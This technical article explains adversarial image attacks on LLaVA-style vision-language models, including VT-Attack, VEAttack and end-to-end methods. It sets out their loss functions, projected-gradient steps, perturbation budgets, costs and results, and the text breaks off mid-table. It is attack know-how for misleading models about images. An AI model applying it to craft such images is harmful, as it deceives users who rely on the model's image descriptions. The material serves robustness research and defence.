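# Adversarial attacks on the visual tokens of LLaVA-type vision-language models

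## How a LLaVA-type model reads an image, and what an adversarial image is

A vision-language model takes an image and text as input and replies in text. People use these models to caption photographs, read documents and answer questions about pictures. Most open models of this type combine an image encoder, which converts pixels into vectors, with a large language model, which writes the reply. The two networks are first trained separately. The combined model represents the image as a set of vectors called visual tokens, one for each region of the picture.

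An adversarial image is a picture that someone has slightly altered to make a model process it incorrectly. Early research on such images focused on classifiers, which assign a picture to one of a fixed set of categories. With vision-language models, an attacker can also target the visual tokens, without using the model's reply to compute the alteration. *Break the Visual Perception* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2024) does this with a method called VT-Attack (Visual Tokens Attack).

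Adversarial images can cause two different failures. A model may misdescribe the picture. In one VT-Attack example, a model correctly reported a dog lying on the ground, but after the attack it reported a person holding a cellphone. A safety-trained model may also comply with a harmful request it would normally decline, which is a refusal failure. VT-Attack produces misdescriptions and was not designed to break refusals. Success at causing misdescriptions does not show that an attack can also break refusals.

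Much of this research uses LLaVA, the Large Language and Vision Assistant. Liu, Li and colleagues introduced it in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (April 2023) and released the code, training data and model. LLaVA's design is unusually simple, and many later models follow it.

### From pixels to visual tokens

This section describes in detail the smaller version of LLaVA-1.5, released in October 2023, which has about 7 billion parameters (7B). The model takes in an image as a grid of 336 × 336 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value, for a total of 338,688 numbers.

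The image encoder is CLIP ViT-L/14, which OpenAI trained on pairs of images and captions so that a picture and its caption would receive similar vectors. It divides the 336 × 336 pixel grid into 24 × 24 = 576 patches of 14 × 14 pixels each. The encoder turns the 588 numbers in each patch into a vector of 1,024 numbers and adds one more vector, the class token, to summarise the whole image. All 577 vectors then pass through 24 layers of self-attention, an operation that lets each vector take in information from the others. As a result, changing a pixel in one patch can alter the vectors of patches far away.

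CLIP's training compares the class token with the caption, but LLaVA discards that token and keeps the 576 patch tokens. Under the default setting for LLaVA, vLLM, a program for running language models, therefore counts one token fewer than the encoder produces. LLaVA takes the patch tokens from the encoder's second-to-last layer. In *Visual Instruction Tuning*, Liu and colleagues compared this layer with the last one on ScienceQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, and measured 90.92% accuracy with the second-to-last layer and 89.96% with the last. They guessed that the last layer concentrates on abstract properties of the whole picture, while the one before it preserves more local detail.

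A small network called the projector converts each patch token from 1,024 numbers to 4,096, the width the language model needs. In LLaVA-1.5 the projector has two layers with a smooth nonlinear function (GELU) between them, and it applies the same weights to every patch token separately. No information moves between patches at this stage, so any damage to a patch token reaches the language model at the same position, though the projector's weights can make it larger or smaller. The 13B model has a wider language model, so its projector outputs 5,120 numbers per token (*X-LLaVA*, 2024).

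Text takes fewer steps to process than an image. The language model looks up each text token, a word or part of a word, in a table of vectors, each with 4,096 numbers. According to Hugging Face's *LLaVa* documentation, the prompt format for LLaVA-1.5 places an image placeholder before the user's question. The software repeats the placeholder once for every visual token, then replaces the placeholders with the visual tokens. If the prompt has 40 text tokens, the language model receives 616 vectors, 576 of which are visual tokens.

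| Point in the model | Shape (LLaVA-1.5, 7B) |
|---|---|
| Image | 336 × 336 × 3 |
| Encoder output, with class token | 577 × 1,024 |
| Visual tokens before the projector | 576 × 1,024 |
| Visual tokens after the projector | 576 × 4,096 |
| Input to the language model, with M text tokens | (576 + M) × 4,096 |

The language model is Vicuna-7B, which has 32 layers with 32 attention heads each (*Not All Attention Heads Contribute to Critical Visual Token Selection*, 2026). It processes visual and text tokens as one sequence and writes its reply one token at a time. It receives the image only as visual tokens and has no access to the pixels.

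This arrangement helps an attacker in two ways. First, neither the encoder nor the projector receives the question, so the visual tokens are identical whether the user asks for a caption or for the colour of a car. If an attack corrupts those tokens, the model answers every question about the image from the same corrupted tokens. Second, the visual tokens vary continuously with the pixels, whereas each text position can hold only one of about 32,000 vocabulary vectors. The attacker can therefore change a pixel by a small amount, such as 3%, and compute which way each visual token will move.

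### Which parts the developers trained

The first LLaVA took 224 × 224 pixel images and turned each one into 16 × 16 = 256 visual tokens. Its projector was a single linear layer, which *Visual Instruction Tuning* writes as H = W · Z, where Z holds the patch tokens, W is the learned weight matrix and H holds the visual tokens after the projector.

Liu and colleagues trained the model in two stages. In the first, they kept the encoder and the language model fixed and adjusted only W, using about 595,000 image–caption pairs. They compare this stage to training a visual tokenizer that suits the existing language model. In the second, they kept the encoder fixed and adjusted W and the language model together on 158,000 examples of instructions and answers about images.

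*Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) then introduced LLaVA-1.5, which moved to the 336-pixel version of CLIP, added the second projector layer and enlarged the second-stage data to 665,000 examples, with the rest of the recipe almost unchanged. The model's language component, Vicuna v1.5, learned to follow instructions only from example conversations, without the reinforcement learning from human feedback that LLaMA-2-Chat received. This matters for refusal failures because an attack can only break refusals that the model learned in training.

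The fixed encoder is the most important part of this recipe for attacks on visual tokens. LLaVA-1.5's encoder has the same weights as the CLIP model that OpenAI published, so an attacker who downloads CLIP has an exact copy of the part of LLaVA that converts pixels into patch tokens, and can prepare an image without running LLaVA. This is not true of every later LLaVA model. The configuration file that the developers posted on Hugging Face for a larger successor sets a separate learning rate for the encoder (2 × 10⁻⁶), which indicates that they trained the encoder too, so its weights probably differ somewhat from OpenAI's.

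The successors also changed the number of visual tokens. LLaVA-NeXT divides a large image into several 336-pixel views and encodes each separately, which can produce up to 2,880 visual tokens, according to *Don't Ask the LLM* (2026). InternVL3.5, a more recent model family, follows the same general plan with 448-pixel images. It merges each 2 × 2 block of tokens into one, reducing a 32 × 32 grid to 256 tokens, according to *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026). Other families, such as BLIP-2, replace the simple projector with a Q-Former, which extracts a selection of visual features for the language model. VT-Attack was tested on models of both kinds.

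### Adversarial images and the perturbation budget

Write x for the original image, with every pixel value scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and x + δ for the altered one. The perturbation δ is another grid of 338,688 numbers, most often positive or negative values close to zero. The perturbation budget, ε, caps the largest of them:

max |δ| ≤ ε

This is a limit on the infinity norm. It caps the change to each pixel value but not the number of values changed, so an attacker will normally change nearly all of them. VT-Attack uses a budget of 8/255, which lets each value move by up to eight of the 255 steps in an 8-bit image, or about 3% of the full range.

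Budgets vary a good deal between papers, and a success rate means little without one. *VEAttack* (Mei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) mainly uses 2/255 and 4/255, and goes up to 16/255 when transferring an image to a model with a different type of encoder. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (Zini, Addad and Kapusta, 2026) uses 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20, or about 13/255, 26/255 and 51/255. Its smallest budget is more than one and a half times VT-Attack's. The paper shows an example at 0.05 that looks the same as the original. At 0.20, a pixel value can shift by a fifth of the full range, so it is much harder to assume that a viewer would notice nothing.

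A perturbation's effect depends on its direction, meaning the particular combination of small increases and decreases in pixel values across the whole image, rather than on its size. When Wang and colleagues added a little random noise to their test images, the average quality score of LLaVA's captions fell from 31.94 to 31.65, while VT-Attack lowered it to 20.33.

How an attacker chooses that combination depends on the goal. An untargeted attack seeks any wrong answer. A targeted attack seeks a particular wrong answer, such as "an ambulance" for a photograph of a tank, which is the example Zini and colleagues give. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models*, express both as optimisation problems. Let M(x + δ, q) be the model's reply to the altered image and the prompt q, and let L be a loss, a number that grows as the reply moves away from a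 reference text. Then, within the budget:

- untargeted: choose δ to maximise L(M(x + δ, q), correct reply)
- targeted: choose δ to minimise L(M(x + δ, q), attacker's chosen reply)

These are end-to-end attacks, because the loss depends on the language model's output. An encoder attack has the same form but computes the loss from the encoder's output. Zini and colleagues use the mean squared difference between two sets of encoder vectors as the loss. Their untargeted attack moves the altered image's vectors away from the original's, and their targeted attack moves them towards those of another image.

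The targeted goal is much harder to reach. With a budget of 0.05, the untargeted attack by Zini and colleagues succeeded on at least 93% of images for each of four models, while their targeted attack succeeded on between 2% and 41%, depending on the model. They paired source and target pictures at random, so the two were usually unrelated. Even so, the gap is to be expected, because almost any large movement of the visual tokens spoils a description, while only a few movements lead to a chosen one.

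### Projected gradient descent

Nearly all of these attacks find δ with projected gradient descent (PGD). The gradient of the loss shows, for every pixel value, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply. Software for training neural networks routinely computes gradients, which developers use to adjust a model's weights. An attacker holds the weights fixed and uses the gradient to adjust the image instead.

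For an untargeted attack, one step of PGD is

xₜ₊₁ = clip( xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ)) )

Here xₜ is the image after t steps, ∇L(xₜ) is the gradient with respect to the pixels and α is the step size. The sign function keeps only the direction, +1 or −1, so every pixel value moves by exactly α however steep its gradient is. Since the budget limits each value separately, there is no reason to hold any of them back. The clip operation then does two things: it returns any value that has strayed more than ε from the original image to the edge of the budget, and it keeps all values between 0 and 1 so that the result is still a valid image. A targeted attack subtracts the step instead of adding it. (The pseudocode that Zini and colleagues print leaves out the sign function, although their text names a sign-based method.)

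VT-Attack uses a budget of 8/255 and a step size of 1/255. If a pixel value starts at 0.500 and the gradient is positive at every step, the value rises to 0.504, then 0.508, and reaches the limit of 0.531 after eight steps. A ninth step would take it to 0.535, but the clip operation returns it to 0.531. If the gradient later turns negative, the value moves back down and can go as low as 0.469. A pixel value that starts at 0.990 can rise only to 1, the top of the valid range, which is less than its budget allows.

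Eight steps are enough to move any pixel to its limit, but attacks run for far longer. Zini and colleagues used 50 steps in their experiments, VEAttack uses 100 and VT-Attack uses 1,000. The extra steps help coordinate the pixels. The best direction for each pixel depends on the current values of all the others, so many pixels change direction along the way. More steps do not always add much, however. Mei and colleagues found that 10 steps of their attack already reduced performance by 84.4%.

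The loss in an untargeted encoder attack measures how far the visual tokens have moved from their original values. On the unaltered image that distance is at its minimum, zero, so the gradient is also zero and PGD has no direction to follow. VT-Attack therefore starts from an image with some random noise added within the budget. Zini and colleagues do the same with noise far too weak to see.

### How much of the model the attacker can see

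Security researchers sort attacks by the attacker's access to the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has gradients for the whole model and can trace a change in the reply back through the language model, the projector and the encoder to the pixels. In a gray-box attack, the attacker has gradients for only part of the model. In a black-box attack, the attacker has no gradients and must send queries and study the replies, or prepare the image on another model and hope that it transfers to the target.

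Papers do not apply these labels consistently. VT-Attack and Mei and colleagues' VEAttack use gradients only from the victim model's image encoder, and their papers call them gray-box. Zini and colleagues assume the same access but call it white-box because the attacker has full access to the encoder. The labels differ only because some describe access to the whole model and others describe access to the encoder alone. Gray-box is more informative because it indicates that the attacker works without the projector and the language model.

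Papers also disagree on how to classify attacks prepared on a substitute model. In their survey, Liu and colleagues count access to a substitute as one form of gray-box knowledge, while Mei and colleagues treat attacks through substitute encoders as black-box. Black-box is the better term if the attacker has no gradients from any part of the victim model.

If a company builds a product on LLaVA-1.5 and keeps its language model weights secret, an attacker still has gray-box access through the public copy of CLIP, as long as the company hasn't changed the encoder.

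### How researchers score an attack

Five scores recur in papers on these attacks. A stronger attack lowers four of them and raises the fifth.

| Score | What it measures | Stronger attack | LLaVA on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIDEr | Overlap between the model's caption and several human captions of the same image, with extra weight for distinctive phrases | Lower | 115.5 (COCO) |
| VQA accuracy | Agreement between the model's short answers and those of human annotators | Lower | 74.5 (VQAv2), 37.1 (TextVQA) |
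| POPE F1 | Combined precision and recall on yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in the image | Lower | 84.5 |
| CLIP score | Similarity, as CLIP computes it, between the clean image and the model's caption | Lower | 31.94 |
| Attack success rate | Share of attempts in which the attack achieves its goal | Higher | Not applicable |

Wang and colleagues measured the clean CLIP score on LLaVA, and Mei and colleagues measured the other clean scores on LLaVA-1.5-7B. Mei and colleagues often report degradation, the percentage of the clean score that an attack removes, so a fall from 100 to 25 is a degradation of 75%. They computed clean scores on complete datasets but attacked scores on samples of 500 images, so small differences are unreliable.

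These scores have different scales and baselines. CIDEr is not a percentage and can exceed 100. CLIP scores fall in a narrow range. The lowest average that Wang and colleagues recorded for any of eight models under attack was 16.76, so a drop from 32 to 20 is most of the way to the score of a caption unrelated to the picture. POPE F1 needs the most care because, when half of the correct answers are "yes", a model that always answers "yes" scores about 67 and one that guesses at random scores about 50. An attacked model with an F1 in the sixties may therefore be ignoring the image entirely.

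Attack success rates depend on how success is judged. For VT-Attack, people judged whether the model's answers fitted the facts. Images with only slight random noise counted as successful attacks 11% of the time on Otter, another vision-language model, presumably because Otter makes mistakes even without an attack. Zini and colleagues used a small language model to judge whether two one-sentence descriptions had the same meaning. This method could count a correct description as a successful attack if it focused on a different part of the scene, so the two sets of percentages are not directly comparable.

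## Aiming at the answer or at the visual tokens

PGD can raise any loss that depends smoothly on the pixels, so an attacker has to choose where in the model to compute the loss. An end-to-end attack computes it on the reply, while an encoder attack computes it earlier, on the visual tokens. The choice affects how much compute each image takes and how well the attack works on questions the attacker did not foresee.

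### The gradient as a chain

Write E for the encoder and P for the projector, so that v = E(x) holds the visual tokens before the projector and h = P(v) holds them after it. Let q be the user's question and y a correct reply. An end-to-end attack uses a loss L(h, q, y), and the chain rule gives its gradient at the pixels:

∇ₓL = J_Eᵀ · J_Pᵀ · ∇ₕL

J_E is the encoder's Jacobian, a matrix that records how strongly each number in v responds to each pixel value. J_P is the projector's Jacobian. The calculation runs from right to left, starting with ∇ₕL, the gradient from the language model. Its 576 × 4,096 entries, about 2.4 million, each give the effect on the loss of a small change in one component of one visual token. Multiplying by J_Pᵀ turns these into 589,824 numbers, one for each number in v, and multiplying by J_Eᵀ turns those into 338,688, one for each pixel value. Software works backwards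 through the layers, keeping each layer's intermediate results in memory, so it never has to write out J_E, which would have about 200 billion entries.

An attacker who computes the loss just after the projector can leave out the language model. If the loss is the mean squared difference between h and its original value h₀, then ∇ₕL is 2(h − h₀)/n, where n is the number of components. That takes one subtraction and no network. Moving the loss to the encoder output removes the projector as well:

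∇ₓL = J_Eᵀ · 2(v − v₀)/n

| Loss computed on | Gradient passes through | What the attacker needs besides the image |
|---|---|---|
| The reply | Language model, projector, encoder | A question and a reference reply |
| Visual tokens after the projector | Projector, encoder | Nothing in LLaVA |
| Visual tokens before the projector | Encoder | Nothing |

J_E appears in every version, because a change to the image can affect the reply only through the visual tokens. In an end-to-end attack, the language model supplies ∇ₕL, which gives the direction of token changes that make a particular reply to a particular question less likely. An encoder attack instead uses a general direction, away from the original tokens. One would expect the end-to-end attack to do more damage on the task it was built for, and the encoder attack to remain more effective on other tasks.

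### End-to-end attacks

An early example comes from Schlarmann and Hein (2023), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Modal Foundation Models*. They attacked OpenFlamingo, which also has a CLIP ViT-L/14 encoder but feeds the visual features into its language model through extra attention layers. They had in mind a third party who posts altered images online to mislead honest users, so they kept to small budgets of 1/255 and 4/255. Their loss is the negative log-likelihood of a human-written caption:

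L = −Σ log Pr(yₗ | y₁ … yₗ₋₁, image, prompt)

At each position l, the model receives the correct earlier tokens of the caption, and the loss grows as the probability of the correct next token falls. The untargeted attack maximises the sum of these losses over all positions, while the targeted attack minimises it for a chosen sentence. Both attacks use APGD, a variant of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically.

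After 500 steps, the average CIDEr score on COCO fell from 84.0 to 9.6 at 1/255 and to 1.7 at 4/255. When Schlarmann and Hein shuffled human captions among the images, the mismatched captions scored about 3, so at 4/255 the model's captions were no better than descriptions of other images. Accuracy on OK-VQA, a set of questions that require outside knowledge, fell from 34.7 to 1.1 at 4/255. The attack needed many steps at the smaller budget. In a test on 100 images at 1/255, CIDEr was 38.6 after 10 steps, 19.4 after 100 and 7.5 after 5,000.

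A loss on the reply is measured against one reference text, but most pictures have several acceptable captions and many questions have several acceptable answers. An attack that makes the reference text unlikely may only push the model to another acceptable reply.

In *Robust CLIP*, Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) dealt with this by running a series of attacks, which they call an ensemble. For captions, they attacked each of the five human captions in turn, using 100 steps of APGD in fast, low-precision arithmetic. They set aside any image whose CIDEr score fell below 10 and ran a slower, high-precision attack on the rest, starting from the most successful perturbation so far. For questions, they attacked the five most common human answers, then pushed the model towards the replies "Maybe" and "Word", which are almost never right.

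The ensemble was stronger than the 2023 attack and faster, averaging 40 minutes on 200 images instead of 5 hours 8 minutes. At 4/255, it cut LLaVA-1.5-7B's COCO CIDEr from 115.5 to 3.1 and its VQAv2 accuracy from 74.5 to 0.0. Mei and colleagues credit the ensemble to the 2023 paper, but that paper used a single attack.

### Whether one image works for every question

Wang and colleagues compared the two approaches on Otter. An end-to-end attack misled the model on 81% of caption prompts but only 14% of general questions, such as whether the picture contains a pen. The 14% rate is barely above the rate for slight random noise. VT-Attack misled the model on 91% of caption prompts and 72% of general questions.

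Mei and colleagues made a more detailed comparison with LLaVA-1.5-7B at 4/255. They used APGD to make a set of attack images for each of three tasks, and tested every set on all three. They ran the same tests on images made with VEAttack, which turns the patch tokens away from their original directions and doesn't use a task.

| Images optimised against | COCO captions (CIDEr) | VQAv2 (accuracy) | OK-VQA (accuracy) |
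|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (clean images) | 115.5 | 74.5 | 58.9 |
| COCO captions | 13.1 | 45.9 | 25.7 |
| VQAv2 answers | 58.5 | 25.3 | 41.7 |
| OK-VQA answers | 43.8 | 53.3 | 14.6 |
| Visual tokens (VEAttack) | 7.1 | 38.4 | 21.9 |

The encoder attack, VEAttack, transfers better across tasks. It lowers VQAv2 accuracy to 38.4, while images optimised against captions lower it only to 45.9. But images optimised against VQAv2 itself lower it to 25.3, so an attacker who knows the task does better with an end-to-end attack. The same holds for OK-VQA. On captioning, VEAttack lowers the score to 7.1, compared with 13.1 for APGD and 3.1 for the end-to-end ensemble. The ensemble also lowers VQAv2 accuracy to 0.0, 38 points below VEAttack.

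VEAttack's advantage on unfamiliar tasks also depends on which end-to-end images it is compared with. On OK-VQA, images optimised against captions reach 25.7, less than four points from VEAttack, a gap that may be partly chance. These images harm OK-VQA far more than images optimised against VQAv2 do, even though both are question-answering tasks. The length of the reference text probably explains this. A caption loss adds up over a whole sentence about the main contents of the picture, so raising it requires broad damage. A VQAv2 answer is usually a word or two, and an attack can make it unlikely while leaving much of the image readable.

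Encoder attacks are also limited in how far they can lower accuracy, because they remove information without determining the answer. A model that can no longer recognize what is in the image will still guess, often correctly.

The results by question type in *QAVA* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) fit this explanation. The paper's attack on InstructBLIP, a model from the BLIP-2 family, cut accuracy from 67 to 22 on open-ended questions but only from 94 to 74 on yes-or-no questions. Reducing accuracy to zero requires steering each reply to a wrong answer, as the ensemble does with "Maybe", and the attacker needs the language model's gradients to do that.

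QAVA computes its loss on the output of the module that connects the image encoder to the language model. In InstructBLIP this module is a Q-Former, which reads the question along with the image, so its output depends on the question, unlike the output of LLaVA's projector. Zhang and colleagues therefore had to supply questions, which they drew at random from VQAv2 regardless of the image. They tested 32 images with 50 questions each, at a perturbation budget of 8/255.

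| Loss computed on | Questions used in the attack | Accuracy on the 50 questions | Time | GPU memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | None | 78.0 | – | – |
| Reply | 1 of the 50 | 57.1 | 208 s | 32.6 GB |
| Reply | All 50 | 42.4 | 7,788 s | 32.6 GB |
| Q-Former output | 10 random | 44.9 | 387 s | 6.3 GB |

With ten irrelevant questions, QAVA came within three points of an end-to-end attack that had all 50 test questions in advance, and took about 5% of the time. One irrelevant question worked nearly as well, bringing accuracy to 45.7, compared with 62.8 for an end-to-end attack that also used one. Zhang and colleagues say they have no explanation for why irrelevant questions work. A likely explanation is that much of the Q-Former's output describes the image whatever the question, so moving that output far from its original value damages the answers to most questions.

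The images also degraded captioning. End-to-end images made with ten random questions lowered InstructBLIP's CIDEr score from 160.5 to 71.4, and QAVA images lowered it to 16.9. But on two of the eight models that Zhang and colleagues tested, both from BLIP-2, an end-to-end attack with 25 random questions reduced accuracy more than QAVA did with ten.

An attacker can also make an end-to-end attack more general by optimising the image over many prompts. In *An Image Is Worth 1000 Lies*, Luo, Gu and colleagues (2024) tried to make OpenFlamingo answer "unknown" to everything, with a perturbation budget of 16/255. Images optimised with one prompt succeeded 22% of the time across a range of tasks, compared with 62% for images optimised with ten. Using more than ten prompts improved the success rate little.

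Their own method, CroPA, reached 74% by perturbing the prompt's vectors during the optimisation as well. The image perturbation δ lowers the loss for the reply "unknown" while the prompt perturbation δₜ raises it:

min over δ, max over δₜ: L(M(x + δ, q + δₜ), "unknown")

The adversarial image has to work even with prompts that counteract it, including ones that no sequence of real words would produce. The attacker then discards the prompt perturbation δₜ and leaves the user's prompt unchanged. A reply counted as a success only if it matched the target exactly, which is much stricter than requiring only a wrong answer. An attack that uses a loss on the reply can therefore work across questions, but making it more general takes more passes through the language model.

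### What each attack costs

Mei and colleagues also compared running times on LLaVA-1.5-7B, scaled to the complete COCO caption test:

| Attack | Loss computed on | CIDEr | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 115.5 | 1.3 |
| APGD | Reply | 13.1 | 25.5 (extrapolated) |
| Ensemble | Reply | 3.1 | 41.9 (extrapolated) |
| VT-Attack | Mainly visual tokens | 12.2 | 65.0 |
| VEAttack | Visual tokens | 7.1 | 8.5 |

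In this captioning test, VEAttack is stronger than APGD and three times faster. Compared with the ensemble, it takes a fifth of the time but leaves a CIDEr score more than twice as high, although both scores are so low that the captions would be useless. On TextVQA, which asks about writing in images, the slower attacks lowered accuracy more. VEAttack cut it to 10.1 in 6.7 hours, APGD to 8.1 in 22.7 hours and the ensemble to 0.0 in 37.8 hours.

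These ratios are rough because Mei and colleagues ran the end-to-end attacks on subsets and scaled the times up to the full datasets. Their headline figure, an eightfold reduction in time compared with the ensemble, comes from a VEAttack run with 50 steps and a perturbation budget of 8/255, which took 5.3 hours. When both attacks use a budget of 4/255, the reduction is about fivefold.

VT-Attack is the slowest method in the table even though it never runs the language model. Leaving out the language model reduces the computation in each step, but VT-Attack takes ten times as many steps as VEAttack.

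Each step of an attack on the visual tokens takes less compute than a step of an attack on the answer, because the encoder is a small part of most models. In the four models that Zini and colleagues attacked, the encoder has from 1.6% (FastVLM-7B) to 18% (Qwen2.5-VL-3B) of the parameters. The share shrinks as developers attach larger language models to the same encoder. It is 0.9% in the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL, so an encoder attack on that model takes about as much compute as one on the 3B version.

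Zini and colleagues measured the memory used by both kinds of attack on Qwen2.5-VL-3B and Granite-Vision, using an 80 GB graphics processor. Optimising through the whole model took 44–47% of the memory (roughly 35–38 GB), while optimising through the encoder alone took 13–16% (roughly 10–13 GB), which fits on a good consumer graphics card. On Qwen, the encoder attack produced an image in about 100 seconds, while an attack through the whole model ran for more than 20 minutes without success. This failure is weak evidence about end-to-end attacks in general, since the ensemble works well on LLaVA, but it does show how much computation it takes to run and tune them.

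### Adding the language model to an encoder attack

If the language model's gradients help so much on a known task, adding them might also improve an encoder attack. Mei and colleagues tested this on LLaVA-1.5-7B by extending VEAttack's loss to include the language model's hidden states, the vectors it computes at each layer while producing a reply.

| CIDEr after the attack | VEAttack | With hidden states added |
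|---|---|---|
| COCO, 2/255 | 10.8 | 12.3 |
| COCO, 4/255 | 7.1 | 7.3 |
| Flickr30k, 2/255 | 10.7 | 10.1 |
| Flickr30k, 4/255 | 6.3 | 5.4 |
| Time on COCO | 52 min | 3 h 11 min |

The joint attack was slightly weaker on COCO and slightly stronger on Flickr30k, another set of captioned photographs, and it took almost four times as long. Once the visual tokens have moved far from their original values, the hidden states computed from them have moved too, so a second term rewarding the same kind of movement adds little. The language model's gradients may still be useful, because the loss added in this experiment did not include the correct answer, which an end-to-end attack uses to set its direction.

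Even when an attacker uses the whole model, the result depends heavily on the encoder. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) compared versions of LLaVA that share a language model but have different encoders, all trained to resist attacks. Attack images made on one version worked well on versions with encoders from the same family, such as those derived from CLIP, but poorly on versions with encoders from other families. Sharing a language model did little to help the attacks transfer.

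## VT-Attack: three ways to damage visual tokens

When Wang and colleagues published VT-Attack in October 2024, untargeted attacks on vision-language models commonly computed their loss on text. Schlarmann and Hein's end-to-end attack used the model's reply, and another group's attack used CLIP's similarity score between an image and its caption. VT-Attack computes its loss on the image encoder's output, adding two terms for the patch tokens and one for the class token.

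In the formulas below, uᵢ is the clean image's patch token at position i, and vᵢ is the altered image's patch token at the same position.

### The feature loss

The feature loss adds up how far each patch token has moved from its clean value:

L_feature = Σᵢ D(vᵢ, uᵢ)

D measures the difference between two vectors. Wang and colleagues used either the mean squared difference or the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. They do not say which one produced each result. The worked examples here use squared distance because it is easier to follow by hand.

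PGD raises this loss by changing the pixels to push every token as far as it can from its starting point, in any direction. Each term in the sum involves a single position, so the loss doesn't measure how the tokens lie relative to one another. Wang and colleagues added a second loss to measure this.

### The relation loss

Self-attention in the encoder acts most strongly between related patches, so tokens from the same object or region end up with similar values. When Wang and colleagues clustered the tokens of several photographs, the clusters roughly matched the objects and regions in the pictures. They reasoned that the feature loss could move tokens a long way and still leave them near the centres of their old clusters, so later parts of the model could still use the grouping.

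The relation loss needs some preparation. Before the attack starts, the attacker runs K-means clustering on the clean tokens. K-means places k centres among the tokens, assigns each token to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its tokens, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments settle. To choose k, the attacker tries a range of values and keeps the one with the best silhouette coefficient. This coefficient is high when tokens lie close to the other members of their own cluster and far from the nearest other cluster. If cᵢ is the centre of the cluster that token i belonged to in the clean image, the loss is

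L_relation = Σᵢ D(vᵢ, cᵢ)

The centres stay fixed for the rest of the attack.

A two-dimensional example shows how the two losses differ. The clean tokens are (0,0) and (2,0), which form one cluster centred at (1,0).

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Squared distance of each from its clean value | Squared distance of each from the centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | (0,0) | (2,0) | 0 | 1 |
| The tokens swap places | (2,0) | (0,0) | 4 | 1 |
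| Both tokens move to the same point | (1,3) | (1,3) | 10 | 9 |

The swap raises the feature loss but does not change the relation loss, because the two tokens are still in the same cluster. The move to (1,3) raises both losses and takes the tokens out of their old cluster.

However, two tokens at (1,3) are closer to each other than they were in the clean image. Wang and colleagues describe the relation loss as disrupting the relationships among similar tokens, but it only measures the distance from a fixed point. An attack can raise it by moving a whole cluster without separating the tokens inside. To break up the cluster, a loss would have to compare the altered tokens with one another.

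The relation loss is also closer to the feature loss than the two descriptions suggest. With squared distances, expanding the relation loss for one token gives

|vᵢ − cᵢ|² = |vᵢ − uᵢ|² + 2(vᵢ − uᵢ)·(uᵢ − cᵢ) + |uᵢ − cᵢ|²

The first term is the feature loss for that token, and the last is a constant. The middle term is positive if the token has moved outwards from its centre and negative if it has moved inwards. For each token in the swap, the three terms are 4 − 4 + 1 = 1, and for the move to (1,3) they are 10 − 2 + 1 = 9. So the relation loss is the feature loss plus a reward for moving outwards. That reward grows in proportion to the distance moved, while the feature loss grows with its square, so the two losses are nearly equal after a large movement. A token that started 1 unit from its centre and has moved 10 units has a feature loss of 100 and a relation loss between 81 and 121.

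Adding the two losses changes even less. For squared distances, the sum equals a constant plus twice the squared distance from the midpoint between the clean token and its centre. An attacker who uses both losses is therefore running one ordinary attack that pushes the token away from a slightly different point.

Unlike the feature loss, the relation loss has a usable gradient on the clean image, because most clean tokens already lie some distance from their cluster centre. This advantage is unnecessary in VT-Attack, which adds random noise to the image before optimizing.

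### The semantics loss and the complete algorithm

The third loss uses the class token. CLIP's text encoder turns a caption of the image into a vector t, and the attack lowers the cosine similarity between t and the altered image's class token z. Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. PGD maximises

L_semantics = 1 / (1 + cos(z, t))

If the similarity falls from 0.3 to 0, this loss rises from 0.77 to 1. Wang and colleagues chose this form to make the loss similar in scale to the other two. They hypothesized that damage to local detail and damage to the overall meaning would reinforce each other.

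LLaVA discards the class token, so the semantics loss can only affect the model's replies indirectly. The class token collects information from the patch tokens as it passes through the encoder's layers, and pixel changes that distort it are likely to disturb the patch tokens too. Unlike the other losses, this one requires a caption and a text encoder that matches the image encoder. The test images came from ImageNet, which supplies category labels but no captions, and Wang and colleagues do not say where they got the captions.

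The complete attack adds the three losses without weights:

L = L_feature + L_relation + L_semantics

The attacker adds Gaussian noise to the image, clusters the clean tokens and then runs 1,000 steps of PGD on the summed loss. One pass through the encoder produces both the patch tokens and the class token, and the caption's vector never changes. Using three losses therefore takes little more compute per step than using one.

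PGD keeps only the sign of the summed gradient, so the loss with the steepest gradient at a given pixel decides which way that pixel moves. One loss can therefore dominate an unweighted sum. Wang and colleagues report no tests with other weights, so their results do not show what the semantics loss could contribute with a larger weight.

### Caption scores on eight models

Wang and colleagues attacked 1,000 random images from the ImageNet validation set with a perturbation budget of 8/255. They asked each model to describe the image briefly in one sentence and scored the caption with CLIP. The models always output the most probable next token, which removed randomness from the replies.

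All eight models date from 2023. LLaVA, Otter, LLaMA-Adapter-v2 and OpenFlamingo use OpenAI's CLIP encoder. BLIP-2, MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP use EVA CLIP, a larger encoder of the same type. mPLUG-Owl2 uses an encoder that its developers trained further. That encoder has no matching text encoder, so the semantics loss could not run on this model. The LLaVA in this test is an early version, not LLaVA-1.5, and has a linear projector and a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 language model.

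| CLIP score (lower means a stronger attack) | Clean | End-to-end | Semantics | Feature | Relation | Feature + relation | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 31.94 | 24.87 | 22.81 | 20.83 | 20.58 | 20.55 | 20.33 |
| Otter | 30.87 | 26.52 | 19.26 | 18.58 | 17.78 | 17.51 | 16.76 |
| LLaMA-Adapter-v2 | 31.49 | 22.14 | 19.92 | 19.54 | 19.32 | 18.63 | 18.18 |
| OpenFlamingo | 31.95 | 24.38 | 19.10 | 17.98 | 17.84 | 17.41 | 17.48 |
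| BLIP-2 | 30.44 | 24.33 | 21.14 | 21.01 | 20.76 | 20.41 | 20.32 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 32.45 | 26.53 | 21.50 | 21.11 | 21.09 | 21.10 | 20.64 |
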